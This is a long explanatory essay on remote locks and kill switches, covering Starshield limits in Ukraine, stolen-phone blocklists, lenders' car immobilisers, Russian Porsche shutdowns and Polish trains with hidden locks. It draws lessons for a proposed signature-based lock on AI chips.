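President Donald Trump said the limits were gone, but Ukrainian defence officials could not yet see any change (Euronews, 2026, *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims*). On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister confirmed stable connections above 400 kilometres (250 miles) an hour (CBS News, 2026, *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*). Less than three weeks later the limit of 161 kilometres an hour was back (Zoria, 2026, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*), and on 16 November soldiers said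 it was still in force (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

The limit matters most to interceptor drones, which have to catch Russian attack drones in flight. Zelensky blamed it for successful Russian strikes on electrical substations. He may be right, but Ukraine's prime minister also expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August, so more would have got through anyway. One Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new limit (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps said the October restrictions had affected military operations only briefly and had harmed civilians more.

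### Who decides, and when it is abuse

Nobody has admitted to ordering the limit. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters the October order came from inside the White House, which was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries (The Straits Times, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). A senior US official said the president had never made such a request, and the White House did not answer questions about whether anyone else had. Musk said any limits on Starshield were a matter for the US military or the president. In November SpaceX told Ukraine there were no restrictions, only a technical problem. Zelensky did not believe it, and American senators demanded to know who had given the order (Bellini, 2026, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*).

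The October incident, at least, may have been an accident. A drone specialist at a Ukrainian charity told Militarnyi that he suspected political pressure but couldn't rule out a software fault. But a fault would not explain why Ukrainian officials who phoned Washington were told that it was a White House decision. If that account is correct, this was abuse as defined here, because someone used a limit introduced against Russian drones to put pressure on Ukraine. Germany was paying for the service, under a contract that reportedly runs until April 2027.

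As another justification, Musk accused Ukraine of violating Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had made a similar argument in February 2023, when she said the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink as a weapon. Enforcing published terms isn't abuse, even when the customer objects. But terms for the civilian service can't explain a limit on Starshield, which SpaceX built for military customers.

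The earlier disputes are easier to classify. Blocking the Russians in February 2026 was not abuse, since SpaceX had never sold them service, though Russian bloggers accused Musk of serving Ukraine's army. Declining to extend coverage to Crimea in 2022 was not abuse either, because no working terminal lost service that SpaceX had promised. Ukrainian officials dispute this and say that Musk's refusal led to deaths. If Reuters's report is right, the order near Kherson would be a clear case of abuse. It would mean that an unelected company head, perhaps with good reasons, cut off an authorised army in the middle of an offensive because he feared where the war was going.

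Under Buterin's scheme, a body that stopped the chips could also blame a technical fault, as SpaceX did. But anyone could at least check which of the three signatures was missing, and so know which body to question. Ukraine, by contrast, spent weeks asking SpaceX, the Pentagon and the White House which of them had slowed its drones.

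## Blocking stolen phones

SpaceX can cut off a Starlink terminal anywhere because no other company's satellites will serve it. A phone works on any of about 800 mobile networks, so hundreds of companies must cooperate to block a stolen one everywhere, and most of them gain nothing from doing so. Phone makers have therefore added a second lock, inside the phone. Most new smartphones have one, but London police still recorded nearly 72,000 phone thefts and robberies in 2025.

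### From a loss report to a refused connection

Operators recognise a phone by its IMEI, a 15-digit number that the phone sends to the networks it joins. The first eight digits give the make and model, the next six are a serial number, and the last digit catches typing mistakes. A phone that takes two SIM cards has two IMEIs, and the operator has to block both.

*Device Blocking and Data Sharing Recommended Practice* (2022), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes how a block should work. The owner reports the loss by phone or online and doesn't need a police report. The operator checks the owner's identity, and staff then look up the owner's calls from the past 30 days to confirm which phone made them. If no other phone on the network has the same IMEI, the operator adds the number to its blocklist within an hour of the report.

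Every hour the operator sends its new entries to GSMA's Device Registry, a shared database, and collects those of other operators. A phone stolen in London could so stop working on every participating network within about three hours. In 2006 Britain's operators promised to block stolen phones on each other's networks within 48 hours, according to GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025).

The block takes effect when the phone next connects to the network. Each time someone switches the phone on or carries it into a new area, the network can look up its IMEI and refuse it service if the number is on the list. Emergency calls and Wi-Fi still work.

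### The lock inside the phone

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It turns on with Find My, which shows owners where their phone is. If a thief erases the phone and tries to set it up again, the phone contacts Apple's servers, which check whether it is still linked to someone's account. If it is, the phone stays on the setup screen until someone signs in to that account. Google added a similar lock to Android in 2015.

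| | Operators' blocklist | Activation lock |
|---|---|---|
| Where the lock is | In each operator's network | In the phone and on the maker's servers |
| When it closes | After someone reports the loss | Before the theft, when the owner sets up the phone |
| What a thief can still use | Wi-Fi, and any network that ignores the list | The parts |
| Usual ways round it | Export, or a false IMEI | Tricking the owner, or selling the parts |

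Owners can also send their phone an order to lock or erase itself. Thieves try to block this stop command. In September 2026, London police officers waded into a pond to recover six phones that a suspect had wrapped in foil to block their signals (Metropolitan Police, *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low*, 2026). Foil doesn't defeat an activation lock, because the lock was already on before the theft. Newer Android phones can also fail closed by locking their screens when someone cuts off their mobile and Wi-Fi connections.

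The activation lock is the closer of the two to Buterin's proposal for AI chips, because the device itself won't work without outside permission. But a phone needs that permission only when someone sets it up, while the chips would need it every week.

### Where London's stolen phones go

By the end of 2024, 130 operators in 42 countries were sharing their blocklists through the registry, according to GSMA. That is about one operator in six. Participation has hardly grown since 2018, when 122 operators in 44 countries took part (The Fast Mode's *Paraguay's Mobile Operators to Connect to GSMA IMEI to Tackle Handset Theft*). Some participants also allow phones stolen in certain countries onto their networks, a practice GSMA calls "cherry-picking".

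An operator might not bother to block a stolen phone, because the victim is another company's customer and whoever ends up with the phone will pay for service.

Thieves can get around the list by sending phones to places where it doesn't apply. In June 2025 Darren Scates, the technology chief of London's Metropolitan Police, told MPs that about 75% of the city's stolen phones went abroad, with about 28% going to Algeria and 28% to China and Hong Kong combined (The National (2025)). Of the roughly 80,000 phones stolen in 2024, that would be about 22,000 to Algeria and the same number to China and Hong Kong.

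These are rough estimates. In October 2025 the police said a single gang might have sent up to 40,000 phones from the UK to China in a year, possibly as much as 40% of all phones stolen in London (Mobile News' *Met dismantles smuggling gang in UK's largest phone theft crackdown*). One gang can't have sent 40% of London's stolen phones to a country that received only 28% of them, so at least one figure is wrong, or the two cover different periods. GSMA admits that exported phones are very hard to count because they disappear from the networks.

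When American operators finished linking their blocklist to foreign ones in 2013, Russia and China were not taking part (Adweek's *International Multi-Carrier Stolen Phone Database is Finally Complete*). American police had already complained that the list had no effect on theft because gangs sold the phones overseas (Engadget, 2013). Some people swap a blocked phone for one blocked in another country whose operators don't share data, so that both phones work again.

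If every exported phone worked again, the share that escapes the lock (c) would be at least 75% for the blocklist. With that rate of escape, a pause on AI would cut computing power by only about 24%, even if 95% of it carried the lock. But phones escape because the lock is in the network, and foreign networks can choose not to enforce the blocklist. A chip that checks signatures itself would stop working in Algiers just as it would in London. The phone figures are therefore a much stronger argument against schemes that need every country to refuse service to forbidden chips than against chips that check signatures themselves.

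### Rewritten and copied numbers

A thief who wants to sell a phone in the country where it was stolen can change its IMEI instead, because the network accepts whatever number the phone sends.

Technical standards have long required makers to prevent such changes but don't specify how, according to *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Makers also had to keep a way of changing the number themselves, because some countries, including Turkey and China, required a phone to keep its original IMEI after a repair. Repairers therefore needed tools that could write it into a replacement part. GSMA says organised criminals targeted service centres, factories and design offices to steal these tools and the secret keys that makers used to sign their software. The three bodies in Buterin's scheme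 would have to protect their keys from thieves with more money than these criminals had.

Changing an IMEI is a crime in Britain, with a maximum sentence of five years. The GSMA knows of only two other European countries with similar laws, Lithuania and Latvia.

A thief can get around a blocklist by changing a phone's identifying number to one that isn't on it. Pakistan made this harder in 2019 by introducing an allowlist, as Ukraine later did for Starlink terminals. People in Pakistan have to register their phones and prove they have paid import taxes. The easiest way to get a stolen or smuggled phone past an allowlist is to copy the number of a registered one, so countries with allowlists have good reason to look for duplicates.

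Several counts suggest that false and duplicate IMEIs are common. Pakistan blocked about 53 million IMEIs in 2019, including 15 million false ones, according to figures the ITU cites. In Colombia, 13% of the IMEIs in use in 2016 appeared with three or more SIM cards within 30 days, which suggests copying, although some people own several SIM cards. The chip maker Qualcomm estimated that 10% to 25% of the IMEIs on a typical network are duplicates. Police in Meerut, India, reported in 2020 that more than 13,000 phones of one brand shared a single IMEI.

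None of these figures is a count of stolen phones. Counterfeit phones often leave the factory with copied or invented IMEIs, and the ITU warns that such phones may account for much of the total. The figures do show that an IMEI doesn't reliably identify the phone that is connecting.

Operators can't simply block every phone that shares an identification number with another, because one of them may be the genuine phone, and its owner has done nothing wrong.

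An allowlist may not reduce theft either. Colombia began registering phones and their owners' names in 2011, and GSMA judges that the scheme cost a lot and made no meaningful difference. GSMA is not neutral, because its members had to pay for the scheme, but Colombia was also considering dropping the registration rules more than a decade later.

The ITU describes a better method, which nobody had put into use by 2020. Each phone would leave the factory with a unique secret key and use it to prove that the IMEI was its own, much as a Starlink terminal proves its identity.

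### Stolen passwords and spare parts

More than 80% of the phones stolen in London in 2024 were iPhones (iDrop News' *London Police Uncover Massive iPhone Smuggling Ring*). Most of those presumably had Activation Lock, but they were still worth stealing. In one investigation, police found that street thieves received up to £300 per phone and that some phones later sold for up to $5,000 in China (Metropolitan Police's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation*). No ordinary iPhone costs $5,000 new, so these buyers may also have been paying for access to the victims' accounts.

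The easiest way to open the lock is to get the password from the owner. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre described the method in *Week 44* (2025). Months after losing an iPhone, the owner gets a text message that appears to be from Apple and says someone has found the phone abroad. The sender is trying to get the owner's Apple password. Le Touz and Puga, researchers at the security company Infoblox, followed a set of fake Apple pages used in such scams to dozens of Telegram groups that sell phone-unlocking services.

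London police reported in October 2026 that criminals were turning to these tricks as phone security improved, and that some threatened victims to get their passwords. A government that wanted its chips working again during a pause might also find it easier to threaten the people who hold the secret keys than to attack the chips. It would have to threaten people in three organisations at once.

Thieves who can't unlock a phone can still sell its screen, camera and battery. Apple extended Activation Lock to some parts in 2024, so a part taken from a locked iPhone may not work fully in another one. Resale of parts will be less of a problem with AI chips, because most of their value is in the processor, which would also contain the lock.

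Nobody publishes the share of locked phones that thieves unlock. Apple could probably estimate it, since its servers handle activations. The company now shares data with London's police on whether stolen phones reconnect to mobile networks (The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026)).

### What the kill switches did to theft

Before phone makers adopted activation locks, American police and prosecutors campaigned for a "kill switch" that would make stolen phones useless. Mobile operators objected strongly, and some critics suspected the operators of protecting their profits. In 2014, Minnesota and California passed laws that required a kill switch in new smartphones from July 2015.

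In February 2015 officials from New York, San Francisco and London announced that in the year after Apple introduced its lock, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, and smartphone thefts fell by half in London.

These are before-and-after comparisons, which can't show how many phones thieves would have stolen without the lock. An earlier report by New York's attorney general gives some idea of the problem. In the first five months of 2014, robberies involving Apple products in New York City were 19% lower than a year earlier, but all robberies were 10% lower. If Apple robberies would otherwise have fallen as fast as the rest, the lock accounts for a fall of only about 10%:

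1 − 0.81/0.90 = 0.10

According to the same report, thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock yet, had risen by more than 40%. This contrast suggests that the lock worked, and it probably did put thieves off iPhones. But some thieves may have switched to Samsungs, in which case comparing the two exaggerates the lock's benefit. For example, if thieves used to steal 100 phones of each kind and then stole 20 Samsungs in place of 20 iPhones, iPhone thefts would fall by 20% and Samsung thefts would rise by 20%, but the total number of thefts would stay the same.

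The figures don't measure the laws' impact, because officials published them months before the laws took effect. By then Apple, Google and Samsung were putting locks in phones sold across the country, so there were no states without locks to compare with Minnesota and California.

A decade later, the share of subscribers who report a stolen phone each year is still about 1%, according to GSMA, which thinks better locks have pushed criminals towards more sophisticated methods. Theft might be even higher without the locks, since phones now cost more and give access to bank accounts. But making phones much less useful to thieves was evidently not enough to stop the thefts.

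### Britain's argument with the phone makers

London's police want Apple and Google to refuse cloud services, such as backups and app downloads, to any phone reported stolen. In June 2025 the police and a committee of MPs pressed both companies to do this at a hearing that Samsung also attended (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). Apple's and Google's servers reach most of the world, so this lock would apply even in countries whose operators ignore the blocklist.

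That October, the committee complained to the Home Secretary that the companies were doing too little (Tahir, 2025, *Phone giants under pressure to 'design out' thefts*). In 2026 the head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, gave the phone makers until 1 June to offer practical solutions and said he would otherwise ask the government to consider legislation. Apple strengthened its devices' security worldwide that year, after more than two years of talks with the police. The police welcomed the change but still want the government to consider a law, so that the companies don't lose interest.

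Phone theft in London is falling. The police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, a drop of 12%. In the first eight months of 2026 they recorded 39,793, down 19% from the same months of 2025. The "four-year low" in the police announcement refers only to August, and August 2026 still had about 20% more offences than August 2022.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to better locks. The police called their data sharing with Apple a significant reason for an 18% fall in iPhone thefts, but they also credited a task force that chases thieves (CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* (2026)). The fall began in 2025, before Apple's change. Offences in Westminster, where the police have concentrated their efforts, fell by almost 50%. iPhones run the same software across London, so policing probably explains much of the difference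 between Westminster and other areas.

GSMA would like phone makers to use the blocklist because so many operators won't. But it has also warned since 2014 that a central kill switch could create an even greater security risk for users. At present, the owner of a wrongly listed phone loses mobile service. If phone makers also acted on the list, the owner could lose much more.

### Blocking phones that nobody has lost

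An attacker could falsely report someone else's device as lost and have operators block it. *Insecurity of Lost/Stolen Phone Reporting Services* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Michigan State University, found six weaknesses that together could allow this. They are in phones and other devices, in operators' reporting systems and in the way operators share their blocklists. The study demonstrated two such attacks on working 4G and 5G networks.

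In the first, they cut off the mobile connection of a home security system. Many alarms use Wi-Fi and keep a mobile connection as a backup, so an attacker who had blocked the backup would only need to disrupt the Wi-Fi to keep an alarm from reaching the owner. The attacker could file the false report weeks or months after learning the device's number, which would make the attack hard to trace. According to Michigan State University, vulnerable modems are used by two companies that together hold more than 41% of the American home security market.

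The second attack was on a new phone, a Samsung Galaxy Z Fold7. The researchers found they could learn its IMEI before the phone went on sale. A single false report can spread from one operator to others, so an attacker might be able to block large numbers of a new model around its launch.

GSMA's recommended check of call records should stop many such attacks, since the attacker has never made a call on the victim's device. But the recommendation isn't binding, and some operators accepted reports about devices on other people's accounts. The researchers propose four remedies:

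- stricter testing of how well devices protect their IMEIs
- stronger identity checks on people who report a loss
- several independent kinds of evidence that the device is theirs
- tighter security requirements for the shared registry

The GSMA has acknowledged the findings and passed them to its device security group. The university describes demonstrations of these attacks and reports no criminal use of them.

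Under the registry's rules, a single malicious or mistaken file could in principle block 15 million phones. One file can hold up to 30,000 entries, and one entry can cover up to 500 consecutive IMEIs, which is useful when thieves steal a whole shipment (GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026)). Operators, manufacturers, insurers and resellers can all add entries. Operators may ignore entries they have reason to think are wrong or malicious, but they would have to notice the problem in time.

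Criminals have already abused phone makers' locks. In May 2014, iPhone owners in Australia found their phones locked, with a message from someone calling himself Oleg Pliss who demanded money to unlock them. The attackers had apparently used stolen passwords to sign in to the victims' Apple accounts and lock the phones with Apple's anti-theft feature, which worked as designed. Later that year, a flaw in Samsung's Find My Mobile service exposed its users to attacks by outsiders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung users vulnerable to DDoS attacks via Find My Mobile service* (2014).

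False reports wouldn't work against Buterin's chips, since his scheme has no list.

### Phones blocked by mistake

In or before 2010, Paul Clarke's phone stopped working about nine months after he bought it on eBay. A shop told him that someone had put it on the blocklist. The staff suggested that he get a receipt from the seller, but he didn't know who she was. He wrote to the regulator, Ofcom, and got no answer. After many calls and emails, his operator, Vodafone, unblocked the phone and told him the block had been a mistake, which "happens quite a lot" (Clarke (2010), in *My phone’s been blacklisted*).

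Readers left similar stories under his post for years. One had left an old phone unused at home for two years and found that an operator had blocked it in the meantime. A single wrong digit could cause such a block, although the check digit at the end of an IMEI should catch most typing errors.

Nobody seems to publish how often such mistakes happen. Li reported in a 2019 GSMA presentation that the registry handled 1.2 million records of lost and stolen devices a month. If one in a thousand of those records was wrong, operators would block about 14,000 phones by mistake every year. The true error rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

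Owners who reported the loss themselves and then found the phone can easily get the block lifted. They prove their identity to their operator, which then removes the entry, and other operators should do the same within an hour of hearing.

Unblocking a phone is much harder when a company other than the owner's operator listed it. Only the company that added an IMEI to the registry can remove that entry, and if several companies have listed the phone, all of them have to remove theirs. The owner's operator can ask for a review, but GSMA tells operators to do this only in exceptional circumstances and otherwise to send customers back to whoever sold them the phone. Someone who bought it second-hand from a stranger may have no way to reach the seller.

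Clarke noticed that he had never proved the phone was his. He had got it unblocked by complaining well and for long enough, and he thought a thief could have done the same.

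## Cars that lenders and manufacturers can stop

Many American car lenders put locks in cars they finance for people with poor credit records, so that they can stop the car when a payment is late. Chinese manufacturers do much the same with concrete pumps sold on credit. These locks are used against the owner, whereas a phone's activation lock protects the owner from thieves. Some carmakers also build in anti-theft locks, and courts order breath-test locks for people convicted of drunk driving. American regulators have examined how lenders use their locks, so there is a count of mistakes that a company has admitted, which is rare.

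### How a lender stops a car

When a driver turns the key, a small current closes a relay, which connects the battery to the starter motor. The motor turns the engine for a second or two, until the engine runs by itself. A starter-interrupt device puts an extra switch in the wire that carries the small current. While that switch is open, turning the key won't start the engine. Opening the switch doesn't stop an engine that is already running, because it no longer needs the starter motor, so the driver can get home but can't start the car again. A device that cut off the fuel instead could stop the car while it was moving in traffic.

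To disable a car, someone at the dealer or lender sends a command from a website or phone, and it reaches the car over a mobile or pager network. Each lender decides how long to wait after a missed payment. USASF Servicing, which handled loans for a chain of used-car dealers in the southeastern United States, had a policy of making the car beep for the first four days and disabling it on the fifth.

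Another version needs no network connection. *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust*, a law review article by Atta-Krah (2016), describes how the lender records each payment on the device maker's website and receives a code that works only for that car. The borrower types the code into a remote control, and the car keeps starting until the next payment is due. The code is a renewable permission and, like Buterin's signatures, can be sent by any means, including a phone call.

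Borrowers usually also get an emergency code that starts the car for 24 hours, though some complained that theirs didn't work or that they got only one a month. Buterin's chips could not have such a code, because a code that let a hospital run its chips for a day would also let everyone else run theirs.

The best-known estimate of the number of vehicles with these devices is about 2 million. It comes from a September 2014 New York Times investigation, which the Bend Bulletin reprinted as *Miss a payment?* (2014). At the time, lenders were using the devices in about a quarter of subprime car loans (loans to people with low credit scores). The 2 million probably included some cars whose owners had already paid off their loans.

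A competent mechanic can bypass a switch in a wire, and it is unclear how many borrowers have paid one to do it. They would gain little, because they would still owe the money and many of the devices contain a GPS tracker that the lender can use to find the car. The lock can be fairly weak because the lender can also go to court or repossess the car.

### The dismissed employee in Austin

In early 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, found that their cars wouldn't start or their horns wouldn't stop honking. The system could sound a car's horn to help repossession agents find a hidden vehicle. Some owners disconnected the battery to silence the horn. Others paid for tow trucks and lost a day's wages, according to CBS News' *Did Internet Hacker Disable 100 Cars?*.

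The dealership first assumed that the cars had mechanical faults. But since mid-February its staff had also noticed odd changes in the business records, one of which now listed Tupac Shakur, a rapper who died in 1996, as the buyer of a 2009 vehicle. Then they found that someone had ordered $130,000 worth of parts and equipment from the company that made the devices. Police traced the activity to the computer of a 20-year-old whom the dealership had dismissed, and said he had used a former colleague's password. They charged him on 16 March, so the sabotage lasted no more than about a month.

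A disgruntled employee disabled more than 100 cars sold by an Austin dealership. The dealership had about 2,300 cars on the road, according to txGarage's *Disgruntled Employee Hacked Austin Car Buyers*, so about 4% of its customers lost the use of their cars.

The device maker, PayTeck, changed all the passwords, told the dealership how to reverse each command and gave the police its logs. Its chief executive told F&I Magazine that this was an "inside invasion" rather than hacking, and that dealers should change their logins whenever an employee leaves. He said some dealers gave the same login to hundreds of employees.

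The dealership would have had to change every password the dismissed man might have known, not just close his account, because he used someone else's. A daily limit on how many cars one login could disable would also have helped, as would requiring a second person to approve each shutdown. PayTeck said nobody else had ever breached its system, which had hundreds of thousands of units in service, but smaller abuses may have gone unnoticed. This man disabled a hundred cars and invented a purchase by a rapper, and the dealership still took a while to suspect sabotage. An employee who disabled one car, belonging to someone he disliked, would probably have got away with it.

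Buterin's scheme also needs several parties to agree, but it needs their agreement to keep the chips running rather than to stop them. A resentful employee who could keep one body from signing for a week could therefore shut down all the chips worldwide. To guard against that, each body would need several people who could each produce its signature alone, which would give a government more people to bribe or threaten during a pause.

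### Three days late

In March 2014, Mary Bolender, a single mother in Las Vegas, needed to take her ten-year-old daughter, who had asthma and a fever of 103.5°F (39.7°C), to an emergency room. The lender had disabled her car because she was three days behind on her loan. She had to pay more than $389 to restart it, which she did not have that morning. The lender disabled her car four times that year, and payment records showed that she was not in default any of those times. Other borrowers told The New York Times that lenders had stranded them in dangerous neighbourhoods or kept them from taking their children to school.

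In many states, a lender may seize a car only once the borrower is in default, which takes at least 30 days of missed payments. Consumer lawyers argued that disabling a car was "electronic repossession" and that lenders should have to wait just as long to do it. Officials in Iowa advised that lenders had to wait 30 days before using the device, 10 until the borrower was in default and 20 more for the borrower to catch up. Connecticut required 15 days' notice and forbade a shutdown that the lender had reason to know would cause serious harm. Wisconsin's consumer office considered the device an unfair way to collect debts. Atta-Krah found that in more than half the states it was unclear whether the devices were legal.

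Bolender's lender used the lock for its intended purpose, to collect a payment, so this was not abuse in the sense used here. It was harsh, though, and other lenders used the lock more gently. Lionel Vead, who ran collections at a credit union in Louisiana, could disable the cars of about 880 borrowers from his phone, and had once done it while shopping at Walmart. But he typically waited at least 30 days, tried to reach the borrower first, and disabled the car only when it was parked at home or at work. None of the borrowers or lawyers the Times interviewed objected to how his credit union used the devices.

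Accounts differ on whether a device has ever stopped a moving car. T. Candice Smith told Nevada's legislature in 2013 that her car had shut down on a Las Vegas highway and careened across three lanes. Her lender, the same company that disabled Bolender's car, called this impossible, and the device's maker, PassTime, said it knew of no such case. Smith and the lender reached a confidential settlement. A correctly installed starter interrupt can't stop a running engine, but one connected to the wrong wire might. The car might also have stalled for another reason, and the device would then have kept her from restarting it.

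### Cars disabled by mistake

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, later found that some companies had disabled cars whose owners were not behind on their payments. Its *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) attributes this to errors in the companies' systems. Some owners could not start their cars. Others heard late-payment beeps whenever they started the engine, often for several days, although they had paid. The CFPB does not name the examined companies in these reports or give a count.

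In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), the bureau alleged that the company had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times since 2016 and sent more than 71,000 false warnings. In at least 5,200 of the shutdowns, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In at least another 1,500, USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car. The company admitted the errors and blamed programming mistakes, systems that failed to communicate, and its staff.

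After the CFPB sued, USASF went bankrupt and never answered the complaint. In November 2024 the court ordered it to pay a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million to consumers, according to the CFPB. Those sums also cover overcharging and other practices unrelated to the locks.

The 7,500 wrongful shutdowns average nearly three a day up to the date of the lawsuit. The complaint doesn't include USASF's total number of customers, but there were at least 64,000 or so, because about that many bought one kind of insurance with their loans. If there were 100,000, the company wrongly disabled a car about 7.5 times for every 100 customers. That is a very high rate for a failure that can make someone lose their job. But USASF's conduct was bad enough to lead to a lawsuit, and careful lenders presumably have much lower rates.

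The locks worked, but USASF sent them commands it should not have sent, because its records of who had paid were wrong. Buterin's scheme has no payment records that could be wrong. A mistake by one of the three bodies would stop every data centre at once, but the bodies would notice within minutes, whereas USASF's mistakes continued for years.

### The case for the device

Lenders, including Bolender's, say they could not lend to many of these borrowers without the device. A dealers' association told California lawmakers in 2012 that the devices allowed lower down payments and better cars. The argument is plausible, because a lender who can find and disable a car loses less when a borrower stops paying and can therefore take more risks. Someone who needs a car to get to work may be much better off with a loan that requires the device than with no loan.

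The main figure in support comes from PassTime, which said its technology had cut late payments from nearly 29% to about 7%. But PassTime sells the devices, and the figure doesn't show whether the lenders also changed whom they lent to or how hard they chased late payers. It also doesn't measure how many more people got loans.

Atta-Krah accepted that the devices helped lenders make more loans and thought this was the problem. A switch in the starter circuit doesn't make a borrower better able to pay. If lenders rely on it instead of checking income, more people will take on loans they can't afford, and investors who buy the loans will share the losses. Atta-Krah wanted lenders to decide whether to make a loan without considering the device, and only then decide whether to install one. That would protect some borrowers from bad loans, but it would also exclude the borrowers the device is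 supposed to help.

If PassTime's figure is even roughly right, the lock works mainly as a threat, because most borrowers can find the money when they have to and few cars need to stay disabled for long. A pause on AI could not work that way, because paying would not end it.

### The Porsches that would not start

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start or stalled straight after starting, though no exact count has appeared. Calls to Rolf, the country's largest dealership group, increased from 28 November, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025). The failures affected every model and type of engine, in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities.

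The Vehicle Tracking System unit in each car had lost its satellite link. The unit is an anti-theft device that can block the engine. Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* explained that the system had treated the loss of reception as an attempted theft. Thieves use jammers to keep a stolen car from reporting its position, so there is a good reason to make a car stop when it loses contact. The harvesters from Melitopol apparently did not stop when they lost contact.

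A representative of Rolf thought someone might have caused the failures deliberately, but The Moscow Times (2025) noted that no evidence of this had emerged. *Porsche in Russia* (heise online) reported that Porsche denied any involvement. A lost signal is the simpler explanation, though it doesn't explain why so many cars lost the signal at about the same time. Russia had been jamming satellite navigation and shutting down mobile internet that year to hinder Ukrainian drones, and this disruption may have contributed.

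Some owners got their cars running by rebooting or disabling the tracking unit, according to the Russian Porsche Macan Club. Within about four days of the first surge in calls, the club was passing on this method without help from the manufacturer, which shows how quickly a workaround can spread when many cars are disabled at once. The fix doesn't establish what went wrong, because switching off the unit could have helped whether it had lost its signal or received a hostile command.

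A Porsche runs without its tracking unit. If the lock on an AI chip were also on a separate component that the owner could switch off, owners of paused chips might bypass it within a week. A lock built into the chip would be harder to bypass.

### Breath tests and an eight-day outage

A breath-test interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver blows into it and passes. Some drivers in Connecticut must also have the device calibrated every 25 to 30 days to keep using the car, which makes it a renewable permission. In March 2026, a cyberattack left Intoxalock, an Iowa company that makes the devices, temporarily unable to complete calibrations (CT Mirror, 2026).

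The outage lasted from 14 to 22 March, according to Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage*. News outlets disagreed widely about how many people it affected. CT Mirror wrote of hundreds of customers in Connecticut and elsewhere, and Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) of thousands unable to drive. Mugglehead had all 150,000 or so of the company's users stranded, which can't be right, because most of them were not due for calibration that week. Even if every device had needed calibration every 30 days, with the dates spread evenly and no extensions, eight days would have stopped

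150,000 × 8/30 = 40,000

cars. The true number was probably much lower, since not every driver is on such a tight schedule.

Staggered dates and month-long permissions spared most of Intoxalock's customers. Buterin's chips would have neither, so an eight-day attack on one of the three bodies would stop every chip unless there was a grace period. Recovery should be easier, though, because a body needs only its secret key and a simple computer to produce a signature, while Intoxalock had to restore the systems that served its customers. Each body could keep a spare signing machine offline in a vault, but it would then have to guard a second copy of its key.

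## The Polish trains that stopped in rival workshops

Several Polish railways ran trains with locks that no manual mentioned, and found out only after trains had stood idle for months and three hackers had read the software. The manufacturer, Newag, denies building in any locks. Borrowers whose lender can disable their car, by contrast, usually know about the device because they agreed to it when they took out the loan.

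### Eleven trains due for an overhaul

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-west Poland, bought eleven of Newag's Impuls electric trains in 2016. Each needed a major overhaul after a million kilometres. By then the warranty had expired, so the railway asked for bids. An independent workshop called SPS offered to overhaul all eleven for about $5.5 million, which was about $750,000 less than Newag's bid, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023).

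The first train reached SPS in the first quarter of 2022. The workshop took it apart, sent the parts to their makers for checks and put it back together, following about 20,000 pages of Newag's instructions. The train would not move. The cab screens showed that it was ready and the brakes released when the driver pushed the lever, but the inverters, which feed the motors, supplied no voltage. The same thing happened to the second train. SPS then coupled a working train to one of the stopped trains to tow it, and the working train stopped too. At the end of 2023, nobody had explained why the working train stopped. An Impuls serviced at another workshop, in Szczecin, would not start either.

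Six of the railway's longest trains were out of service, so it had to cut its timetable and crowd passengers into shorter trains. SPS faced contractual penalties of more than $1,000 a day. Newag said publicly that someone had interfered with a security system, but SPS could find no mention of such a system in the instructions.

Someone at SPS then searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team that had done well in hacking competitions. Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz took the job.

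### Forty-eight minutes to spare

The three had no documentation for the train's main computer and no ready-made way to read its software. They eventually copied the memory of computers from trains that ran and trains that didn't, and compared the copies. The comparison was slow because almost every train had a different version of the software, but they found that some stored settings differed between the two groups.

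After about a month and a half, SPS told the researchers that the railway meant to cancel the contract within a week and turn to Newag, even for trains that had not yet been overhauled. One of the two spare computers had stopped responding early on, and the other burned out the night before the railway's representatives were due. The researchers built one working computer out of the two. The train started at 8:42 a.m., the representatives came at 9:30, and SPS kept the contract.

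That was in August 2022, according to a talk the researchers gave at a hacker congress in Germany (Redford, Q3K and MrTick, *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, December 2023). By then the first train had been in the workshop for at least four months, though the overhaul took up part of that time.

As with Windows activation, the first bypass took skilled people months, but later ones took very little time. The researchers had turned their method into a program, and the summary of their 37C3 talk, *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains* (2023), mentions running it on a dozen trains.

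### What the software checked

It took the researchers several more months to work out why the trains had stopped. They found different conditions in different trains.

| Condition | When the train stopped |
|---|---|
| Location | After at least 10 days inside one of several workshops |
| Standstill | After more than 21 days without moving |
| Parts | When someone had replaced a component and its serial number no longer matched |
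| Distance | After a million kilometres |
| Date | From 21 November 2021, or so the programmer apparently intended |

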